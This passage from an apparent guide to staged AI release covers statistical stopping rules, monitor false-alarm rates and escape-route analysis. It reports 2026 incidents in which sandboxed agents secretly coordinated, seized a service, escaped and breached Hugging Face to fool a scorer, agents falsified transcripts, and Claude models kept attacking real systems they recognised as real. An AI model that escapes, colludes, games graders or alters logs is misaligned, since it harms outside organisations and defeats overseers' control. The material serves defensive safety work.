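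3 × (sessions a day in the next stage) ÷ (failures allowed a day × sessions a day in this stage)

Each stage of the invented release is ten times as large as the one before, so the formula gives 3 × 10 ÷ 2, or 15 days, for each of the three stages before general access, and 45 days in total. If the company skipped wider outside access, the release would grow a hundredfold after limited outside access, which would then have to last 150 days. The length of a stage depends on how many times larger the next stage is, whatever the current stage's size.

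Two deletions a day would still be a bad result, and each would fire the company's single-event trigger. A version that passes the gate usually has a failure rate below the ceiling. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 sessions has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000,000 without a failure. At a true rate of 1 in 3,000,000, the chance is 37 percent, and at 1 in 10,000,000 it is 74 percent. The company should therefore expect to fail the gate fairly often unless the agent is about ten times safer than the gate requires.

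For a less serious failure, the company could keep counting after the first case instead of stopping. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a single failure lengthens a 15-day stage to about 24 days.

A clean session is evidence only about the version that ran it, so a company that changes the model every two weeks restarts the count each time. During limited outside access, two weeks produce 280,000 sessions, which can support a ceiling on the failure rate of about 1 in 93,000 at best. The company can freeze the version until the stage ends, or argue that an update is too small to matter. The second option may be reasonable for a corrected spelling in a menu, but it relies on somebody's judgement instead of a count.

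A larger stage produces both evidence and failures faster. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the company takes a day to recognise a failure. The expected number of failures in that day is 0.2 during limited outside access, 2 during wider outside access and 20 under general access. Some failures also take time to appear, such as a faulty edit that breaks a customer's software at the end of the month. The plan should therefore require both a minimum number of sessions and a minimum number of days for each stage.

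### Checking the results more than once

The rule of three applies when no failures have been observed. For common events, the company compares the new version with the reference version, as in its trigger for undone edits. During limited outside access, about 2,000 sessions a day use the reference version and 18,000 use the new one. Suppose users undo all the agent's edits in 10 percent of sessions with the reference version.

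The company can express the difference between the versions as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). If the versions are equally good, a single comparison gives a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

A team with a dashboard will check the results more than once, and each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5 percent with one look to 14.2 percent with five evenly spaced looks, 37.4 percent with a hundred and 53 percent with a thousand. The five-look figure is lower than the 22.6 percent expected from five looks at separate data, because each look includes the data from earlier ones and the results tend to agree. These figures count differences in both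 directions. A trigger that fires only when the new version is worse would give a false alarm about half as often, or about 7 percent of the time over five looks.

Medical statisticians dealt with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Interim analysis and early termination of trials* (Lydersen, 2010) gives the z-scores for two standard methods that keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

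| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.040 |
| False alarms over all five looks | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look at the data. The O'Brien-Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one, until the threshold at the last look is close to that of an ordinary test.

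Suppose the company checks the results once a day for five days, and the new version raises the share of undone sessions from 10 to 12 percent. After one day the z-score would be about 2.6, so the company would stop under Pocock's method but continue under O'Brien-Fleming. After two days it would be about 3.7, enough to stop under either method. Waiting the extra day means about 360 more sessions of wasted work for users, but O'Brien-Fleming needs less data if the trial runs to the end. In Lydersen's example, a trial that would need 126 patients with a single check needs up to 130 with O'Brien-Fleming and 155 with Pocock.

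Pocock's method is usually the better choice for a harm trigger, because the trigger is meant to detect harm early. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, used both methods. At the first look, its boundary was a z-score of 2.37 for harm and 4.33 for benefit. A staged release can likewise require less evidence to stop early than to advance early.

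Both methods assume the team has fixed the number and timing of its looks at the data. With a later technique, alpha spending, the team sets in advance how much of the 5 percent it may use up as the data accumulate, so a look can come a few days late. Interesting recent numbers are still not a valid reason to schedule an extra look.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) recommends writing stopping boundaries down beforehand but treating them as guidelines rather than automatic triggers, because an independent board has to weigh harms against benefits. The invented company has no such board. Its rollback is easier to reverse than the end of a trial, so it can roll back automatically and weigh the benefits afterwards.

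*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) presents a method for people who monitor results continuously. Someone who keeps testing at the 5 percent level and stops at the first significant result is certain to get a false alarm eventually. With always-valid tests, the chance of ever getting one stays at or below 5 percent, however often the team looks and whenever it stops.

The method uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the versions differ divided by the probability of that data if they don't. Because the size of any difference is unknown, the test averages the ratio over a range of possible sizes. The company stops when the ratio reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

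Continuous checking requires stronger evidence at any moment. In the version of the test that Johari and colleagues analyse, the z-score has to reach at least about 3.0, compared with 2.4 for five looks with Pocock's method. With the two-point rise in undone sessions, the company would typically stop during the second day. The company has to guess in advance how large a difference to expect, but the guess can be rough. In simulations, a guess that was off by a factor of ten lengthened the average test by less than 5 percent.

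Software engineers already use such tests for canary releases. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a system in which each copy of the software reports its errors to a central log, and engineers end the canary as soon as the new version is clearly worse. If the two versions are nearly identical, the test could run for a very long time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) therefore adds a rule for accepting that the versions are close enough, which gives engineers a maximum sample size to plan for.

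### Wald's test for minor failures

Some failures are too common for the rule of three and hard to compare with an earlier version. Suppose the agent sometimes leaves temporary files in a user's project. The company decides this is tolerable in 0.1 percent of sessions and unacceptable in 0.3 percent. It wants a rule for deciding, after every session, whether to stop the release, pass it or collect more data.

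Abraham Wald devised such a rule during the Second World War. *Sequential Analysis* recounts that the American authorities kept it secret because it saved so much inspection work. When he could publish, Wald emphasised in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) that investigators themselves decide which risks of a wrong decision they can accept. The invented company accepts a 5 percent risk of stopping a tolerable version and a 10 percent risk of passing an unacceptable one.

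The test starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after each session:

- After a failure, multiply by 0.003/0.001, which is 3.
- After a clean session, multiply by 0.997/0.999, which is about 0.998.
- Stop the release if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05, which is 18.
- Pass the release if the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), which is about 0.105.

Two failures can raise the ratio to 9 at most, so they never stop the release by themselves. Three can raise it to 27, but each clean session lowers it, and after 202 clean sessions three failures are no longer enough to stop the release. The company can turn the whole test into a table that reviewers can use without calculating anything.

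| Failures so far | Stop if the latest failure came by session | Pass at session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,124 |
| 1 | – | 1,673 |
| 2 | – | 2,222 |
| 3 | 205 | 2,772 |
| 4 | 754 | 3,321 |

If reviewers read 500 sessions a day, a bad version could trigger a stop on the first morning, and a version with no failures would pass on the third day. The test takes about 2,200 sessions on average if the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and about 1,800 if it is 0.3 percent. A fixed-sample test with the same two risks would take about 3,900 sessions and would stop the release at eight failures.

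The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two limits. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely adopted it because researchers might never reach a decision. For the temporary files, the test would need an average of about 3,000 sessions at the rate that takes longest to test, which is manageable, but it has no fixed maximum. The company could set a maximum of 8,000 sessions and hold the stage if the result is still undecided by then.

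A pass applies only to the version and conditions tested. If an outside software library changes a month later and the agent begins leaving more files, the month of good results would hide the change for some time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by tracking the logarithm of the same ratio but never letting the total fall below zero, so earlier successes can't accumulate and offset later failures. However, a CUSUM chart left running long enough will eventually give a false alarm, so the company has to choose how many months it would like between false alarms.

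### When most alerts are false

The calculations so far assume that reviewers can recognise a failure when they read a session. Under general access, reviewers could not read all 2,000,000 sessions a day, so the company would rely on an automatic monitor to choose which ones they see. If real failures are rare, even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000,000 sessions contain a failure. The monitor flags 80 percent of the sessions with failures and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

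| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| No failure | 1,999,980 | about 2,000 | about 1,997,980 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | about 2,016 | about 1,997,984 |

Only 16 of about 2,016 flags, or 1 in 126, are real. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need 168 hours to check one day's flags. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than 1 harmless session in 125,000.

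With the same monitor and failure rate, staff use would produce about two false alarms a day and one real failure every 50 days. One engineer could easily check those flags, so the company might not foresee that general access would require a whole department to do the same work.

A trigger should therefore not fire on a single flag, because the monitor raises 2,000 a day. The daily number of flags is also a poor trigger. If real failures doubled from 20 to 40, the monitor would raise about 16 more flags, but the daily total varies by about 45 through chance alone. The company would do better to count only the flags that a second check confirms. Suppose a slower monitor examines every flag, confirms 90 percent of the real failures and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the others. Reviewers would then receive about 34 cases a day, of which about 14 would be real, and the company would miss about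 six of the 20 failures instead of four. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models with similar training.

### Weighing false alarms against missed failures

With a fixed sample, a lower threshold catches more bad versions but also stops more good ones. Making both errors rarer requires more data or better measurement. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on factory inspection, gives the usual compromise as a 5 percent risk of rejecting an acceptable batch and a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad one, and suggests reducing whichever risk is more costly.

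The usual error rates protect the supplier more than the customer, because they make a test less likely to reject a good product than to accept a bad one. For a safety trigger, that priority is probably wrong. If the invented company swapped the two rates in its test for temporary files, three failures within 524 sessions, rather than within 205, would stop the release. A version with no failures would need 1,443 sessions to pass instead of 1,124.

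The company can now also replace the provisional threshold of 35 false reports in 3,500 sessions. Suppose a good version makes false reports in 0.5 percent of sessions and a bad one in 1 percent, and that one version in ten is bad. An unnecessary rollback costs $50,000, and leaving a bad version in place for another week costs $500,000, including losses to customers. The expected cost of each threshold for one week is the sum of these two costs, each multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

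| False reports that trigger a rollback | Chance of stopping a good version | Chance of missing a bad version | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | under 0.1% | 48% | $23,900 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 18% | $9,000 |
| 26 | 3.4% | 4.9% | $4,000 |
| 22 | 17% | 0.8% | $7,900 |

The provisional threshold was 35 failures, which is 1 percent of 3,500 weekly sessions. It would miss a bad version almost half the time, because a version that fails in 1 percent of sessions on average will often have fewer than 35 failures in a week. A threshold of 26 has the lowest expected cost, so the company adopts it.

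The cost estimates can be rough. A tenfold error in the cost of a missed failure moves the best threshold by three or four reports, to 29 if the cost is $50,000 and to 22 if it is $5,000,000. Including customers' losses matters more than estimating them accurately. The company pays for an unnecessary rollback itself, but customers bear much of the cost of a missed failure, so a calculation that counted only the company's own costs would set the threshold too high.

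These percentages apply to a single week. The trigger covers any seven consecutive days, so the company would in effect check the count every day and get more false alarms over the whole stage. It can check once a week instead, or simulate the stage a few thousand times and adjust the threshold until the total number of false alarms is acceptable. False alarms also do harm that is hard to measure, because engineers who have rolled back three good versions may hesitate to roll back the next time the trigger fires.

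### Where the calculations break down

In the forms above, all these methods treat sessions as independent, but real sessions are clustered. The 28,000 staff sessions came from 400 people who ran about 70 each, mostly on the same company's code. If the agent deletes data only when a computer has an unusual folder structure, a person without that structure won't see the failure, however many sessions they run.

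In the worst case, the company has 400 observations instead of 28,000. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in 400 people affected, or 3,000 of the 400,000 customers expected under general access.

Statisticians often make a rough correction by dividing the number of sessions by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per person and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike one person's sessions are. If m is 70 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 7.9. The 28,000 sessions then count as about 3,500 independent ones, and the bound on deletions under general access rises from 214 a day to about 1,700. The company would have to estimate ρ from more common failures, since it has no deletions to measure.

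The correction for clusters of users does not account for causes that affect everyone at once. A faulty update to a popular software library could make thousands of sessions fail in the same hour, and agents that coordinate with one another also break the assumption of independence. A longer stage might make the company's record more informative about such events because it would include more updates, but adding users would not help much.

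Early users also differ from later ones. The company's programmers know the agent's habits and write careful instructions, and presumably none of them is trying to use it against a stranger. If one general user in 1,000 has that aim, the agent will face attempts that are absent from the clean staff record. Comparing users who receive an update with those who stay on the reference version helps to show whether the update made things worse, much as Ciolino and colleagues suggest comparing patients with others enrolled at the same time instead of with historical records. But this comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

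The agent's permissions also change between stages. Users have to approve deletions during wider outside access but not under general access, so three million sessions without a failure may reflect the users' caution as much as the agent's reliability. The company can partly correct for this by counting a failure whenever the agent proposes an unauthorised deletion, even if the user refuses it. It could also let the agent delete without approval for 1 percent of users first, and start a new count of sessions.

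Finally, some harms are so severe that their acceptable rate is too low to verify by counting events during the release. If the agent could expose a hospital's passwords and shut down its systems, the company might want a ceiling of one such event in a billion sessions. To verify that, it would need three billion clean sessions, or more than four years of general access, and it would be running the risk throughout. For these harms, the gate has to rely on evidence from before the release, such as sandbox tests designed to provoke the failure and limits on permissions that hold even if the agent misbehaves. The company can still count milder events that might lead to the harm, such as attempts to open password files, and set thresholds for those. It usually has to use judgement to decide how well they predict the severe event, because there are too few severe events to check against.

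## Why leakage and escape routes are hard to list in advance

Sandboxes, permission limits and other barriers against rare harms protect people only if they block every route to the harm, so the developer needs a list of the routes. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems from environments that should have had no way out.

The list has to cover leakage, in which weights, access, outputs or information reach people the stage was not meant for. It also has to cover escape routes, the paths by which a system's actions reach something outside its permitted environment.

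### What can get out of a stage

| What gets out | What a trigger could observe | What a rollback can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An unusually large transfer from the servers that store them, or a copy on a public site | Nothing, once an outsider has a copy |
| Access by people the developer has not approved | Sessions that match no approved person | Further use, but not what people have already done or learned |
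| Outputs that others copy or train on | One account, or several linked accounts, collecting answers in bulk | Further collection only |
| Confidential data | A decoy password or customer record appearing outside the company | Very little; the developer can replace a password, but readers keep what they have read |
| An agent's actions on outside systems | Any contact with an address that is not on the permitted list | The agent's further actions; the owner of the outside system has to repair the rest |

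In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Meta had vetted the recipients, but each of them held a complete copy, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to leak the weights. A trigger set for the first public copy would have fired within days, but Meta would have had no effective action to take in response.

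A developer that hosts its own model can watch for large transfers that might be stolen weights, though these get harder to spot as a release grows. Suppose the invented coding agent's weights take up 200 gigabytes and an average session sends the user 50 kilobytes of text. Staff use produces 0.1 gigabytes of outgoing text a day, so a copy of the weights would equal more than five years of that traffic. General access produces 100 gigabytes a day, and a thief who copied the weights over a month would increase the traffic by less than 7 percent. The company therefore can't set one traffic limit for every stage.

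People can copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs, without its weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples they generated with one of OpenAI's commercial models. A trigger on bulk collection would detect one account making 52,000 requests. If 500 accounts shared the work, each would make 104 requests, about three weeks of normal use for one of the invented company's customers.

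Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, to a limited number of companies. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced this plan, a handful of outsiders in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group also used information leaked from another company, and that it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

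Approving a company does not establish who will log in. A trigger could suspend any session whose account does not match a list of named individuals at each approved company and its contractors. Someone who borrowed an approved person's account would still get through.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability, and ran the models in sandboxes without direct internet access. The sandboxes shared an internal service that agents could use to fetch software packages.

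OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, when an agent that lacked a file during a training run used the package service to leave a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and let the tests resume on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online,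 agents reached the internet by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, partly with login credentials that others had left exposed on the internet, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so a simpler way of cheating would have worked. A planner trying to predict this attack from its motive would have had to foresee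 the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

The figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. But they had more than a thousand transcripts and the agents' own messages, so the broad account doesn't depend on OpenAI's description of events.

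### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments.

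In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address shared the fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

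Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. That explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. The affected organisations needed the same protection whichever kind of failure it was.

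| Developer | Assumption that failed | Criterion that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sandbox without direct internet access is isolated | Any contact with an address that is not on the permitted list, by any route, stops every run that shares a service with that sandbox |
| OpenAI | Agents in separate sandboxes cannot communicate | Any message between two isolated agents stops every run that shares the channel |
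| OpenAI | Fixing the known weaknesses closes the route | Tests resume only after the strongest available model has tried, and failed, to get out through the repaired service |
| Anthropic | The partner's machines have no internet access | No run starts if a trial connection to an outside server succeeds, and any outside contact during a run stops it |

These criteria are easy to write in hindsight, but they don't require anyone to predict how an agent will get out, because they describe the boundary and treat any crossing as a failure. The first would have been met around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Such a rule would also stop harmless work if its list of permitted addresses were incomplete, because some of OpenAI's training runs had permission to use parts of the internet.

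OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June but had no rule requiring anyone to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI is now developing triggers for attempts to get around a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

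### Four ways to draw up the list

Engineers in other industries have several methods for finding failures before they happen. In one, failure mode and effects analysis, they take each part of a system and write down how it could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This can rank a minor failure above a severe one. At the invented company, a rare deletion of customer data might score 10 × 2 × 3, or 60, and a common formatting error 3 × 8 × 3, or 72. The company should deal with the most severe failures first, even when their combined scores are lower.

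This method is good at finding broken parts, but an agent can also get out through a part that works normally. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could leave messages using only the minimum permissions needed to fetch packages. As METR understands it, the makers of the package service had not specifically designed it to stop users from communicating. An engineer listing the ways the service could break would have had little reason to include this messaging.

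A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must happen together, provided they are independent, and adds the probabilities of alternative routes, which is accurate when those probabilities are small. Suppose the harm is that the invented coding agent sends a customer's file to an outside address without approval. On one route, the approval prompt fails to appear and the network block also fails, each in one session in 1,000, which gives a combined probability of 1 in 1,000,000. On another route, the agent passes the file through a permitted service, with no second barrier, in one session in 100,000. The total is 11 in 1,000,000. An analyst who forgot the second route would underestimate the risk elevenfold, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

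Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrates on control. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they give and what information they get back. They consider four ways in which each command could lead to a loss:

- Nobody gives the command when the situation requires it.
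- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or continues too long.

Finally, they look for the reasons each of these might happen. For the command "stop the test", analysts would ask what the on-call staff need to know before they give it. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages between agents. STPA is well suited to finding such gaps. Its weakness is that analysts usually draw the diagram from the intended design. If nobody meant two agents to communicate, the diagram may have no line between them.

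In red-teaming, people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. When OpenAI's strongest models attack its sandboxes, they also try to contact agents they should be isolated from, as the agents did in July. Red-teaming can reveal routes that are missing from every diagram. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either the barrier was strong or the attackers were not good enough. The record should therefore include which model made the attempt, what permissions it had and how long it tried. The rule of three does not apply, because a hundred failed attacks are not a random sample of the attacks that a later model will make.

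A small company could draw a fault tree for each of its few worst harms, use STPA to analyze the decisions that stop a stage, and give both analyses to the red team as a starting point. The red team should also have time to work without them, or it may only test what the analysts already suspected.

### The barrier register

All four methods produce a list of barriers that the release depends on. In a barrier register, each barrier has a test that shows whether it works and an alarm that goes off when something gets past it. The invented company might work through one barrier for wider outside access, the stage in which users approve any command that uses the internet. In this example, each session runs on a machine that the company hosts.

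| Part of the entry | First draft | After the engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The agent cannot use the internet without approval | No data goes from a session to an outside address without the user's approval, whichever service carries it |
| Depends on | The approval prompt | The approval prompt, the network rules, the package service and the server that runs all three |
| Test | Checked at launch | Every hour, a test session tries to reach an outside server that the company owns, directly and through each permitted service; two test sessions also try to exchange a message |
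| Alarm | The agent's command log | A separate system compares network records, which the agent cannot change, with users' approvals |
| Test of the alarm | None | Once a day, an engineer makes an unapproved connection from a test session, and the alarm must sound within five minutes |
| Action | Investigate | After one unapproved contact by a real session, the engineer on call turns off internet access for all sessions within 30 minutes |
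| Expiry | None | Seven days after the last full review, or at any change to the model, the network or a permitted service |

The first draft describes how the company assumed the barrier worked. To fill in the second row, the engineers list every service that a session can reach and find that the package service can fetch files from the internet without triggering the approval prompt. They also find that the prompt, the network rules and the package service all run on one server, so a single fault could disable all three at once. The company removes the package service's internet access and moves the network rules to another machine.

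An agent may be able to falsify a record of its own actions, which affects where an alarm should get its data. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. A developer that has not checked its own logs should take the alarm's data from a source the agent can't write to, even if OpenAI's logs were safe.

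An hourly test limits how long a simple mistake can go unnoticed. If someone changed a network setting just after a test, the fault would last almost an hour, during which about 8,300 of the stage's 200,000 daily sessions would run. Testing every five minutes would reduce that to about 700.

Whoever decides on the next stage should treat a barrier as absent if its test is missing or expired. This rule would have helped Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines had internet access. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking all internet paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem, and a register would have shown that this check was missing.

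### Why no list is complete

A register can be missing a route even if every barrier on it passed its tests, and there are four reasons to expect that one is missing.

Models change between the test and the release. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As training went on, the model more often probed computer systems unrelated to its task. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about equally common, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply. A developer that only counted messages would have seen little change. This was one training run, examined afterwards, so it does not establish a general trend, but it shows why a new version should have to repeat every test. OpenAI says safety cases for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at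 each new level of capability.

Barriers that look separate can depend on the same thing. Suppose each of three barriers fails with a probability of 1 in 100. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 1 in 1,000,000. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password, that probability rises to about 1 in 1,000. In the Hugging Face incident, one package service supplied the agents with software, carried their messages and gave them a way out. Agents also left keys and code in the service's storage, and on 19 July agents running a different model found these and used them to regain administrator control. A developer who had examined each model separately would have missed that connection.

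Harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. If the invented coding agent has 40 permitted actions, the company can review them all in a day. But those actions can form 1,560 ordered sequences of two different actions, 59,280 of three, and about 79 million of five. Most of these sequences are harmless, but nobody can review them all. With many agents the number grows further, because one agent can use what another has found. METR reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. In the Mythos case, outsiders combined a contractor's access with information from an unrelated leak.

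Finally, test conditions differ from conditions in use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a safety case applies to a given context, so evidence from one context may not carry over to another. Sometimes the test is harsher than actual use. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround its public products. That is reassuring about use by ordinary customers, but not about a release stage that runs without those protections.

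Tests can also miss conditions that are common in use. The 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks apparently encouraged agents to look for a way out. Users often set impossible tasks, such as summarising a document behind a broken link. The invented company could therefore include impossible tasks in its sandbox tests and count how often agents try to get around a barrier. A model's beliefs about its surroundings also affect its behaviour. Two of Anthropic's three models continued after seeing evidence that a target was real, because they had concluded that it was part of the exercise. Likewise, a model may behave well in a simulation only because it recognises that it is in one.

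An incomplete list is still useful. Anthropic's models got out through an open internet connection, a route that any of the four methods would probably have identified. Unlisted routes matter more as agents get better at finding them.

A developer can also shorten the list by removing routes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and heavily restricted outgoing traffic. These restrictions make research less convenient, and they did not close every route. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through an error in the network settings. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes. Even after removing the routes it knows about, a developer needs a trigger that fires on any crossing of the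 boundary.

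## Monitoring for failures nobody described in advance

A trigger on the boundary catches an agent that leaves its permitted environment, but an agent can also do harm inside it. The hypothetical coding agent might start deleting slow tests so that the rest finish sooner, or copy a paid library's code into customers' projects. No criterion in the company's plan covers either failure. To find such failures, the company has to look for signs more general than a particular fault, such as a difference between two versions or an effect that no user requested.

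### Comparing two versions on the same requests

In shadow running, the new version works on copies of live requests while the old version keeps serving users. The invented company could do this with one staff session in 20. Each shadow session would run in a sandbox, starting from a copy of the user's project, and engineers would read the sessions in which the two versions differed most.

*Governed Capability Evolution* defines the divergence on request t as

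Δ_shadow(t) = d(y_old(t), y_new(t))

where y_old and y_new are the outputs of the two versions and d is a measure of distance. For a coding agent, d could be the share of commands that only one version ran. If the old version ran eight different commands, the new one ran ten, and six were the same, there were 12 different commands in all. Only one version ran the other six, so the distance is 0.5.

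Language models often respond differently to the same request, so the company should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ by 0.4 on average, a distance of 0.5 between the old and new versions is a small change.

The prototype in *Governed Capability Evolution* logs divergence at three levels, which would look like this for the coding agent:

| Level | What the company compares | A difference worth reading |
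|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The final edit and the closing message | The new version changes nine files where the old one changes two |
| Governance signals | Blocked commands, requests for approval, alerts from monitors | The new version asks to delete data twice as often |
| Traces | The order, number and timing of commands | The new version repeats a failed command 30 times |

In experiments on a simulated robot arm, shadow running found 40 percent of the faults detected before activation, after sandbox tests had missed them. One kind, unstable retrying, never appeared in the sandbox. The researchers planted the faults and simulated the live conditions, so the percentage could be quite different for a coding agent.

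Comparing versions can also reveal harm that per-action limits miss. The same paper describes a robot gripper whose new version grips 40 percent harder and skips an optional alignment check. Every grip stays below the force limit, so a monitor that checks each action separately would not flag the change. A comparison would show the anomaly rate rising from 0.05 to 0.18.

Shadow running takes extra computing and engineers' time, and it can't show how people would react to the new version, because nobody sees that version's answers. To learn how they react, the company has to keep some users on the old version and give the new one to the rest, as it already does to compare undone edits. This exposes the second group to the new version's faults. Neither kind of comparison finds a fault that both versions share.

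### Replaying old conversations

A developer can make a similar comparison before release by replaying past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next answer. They then searched the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, measured how often each known kind occurred, and repeated the measurements on real traffic after release.

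Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

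The predicted frequencies were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of a behaviour per 100,000 answers, when the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* reports that the company has started using replay in its pre-release safety reviews.

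Agents are harder than chatbots to test by replay or shadow running. If the new version chooses a command that the old one never ran, somebody has to supply the result. Running the command on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, and reconstructing every outside system is often impossible.

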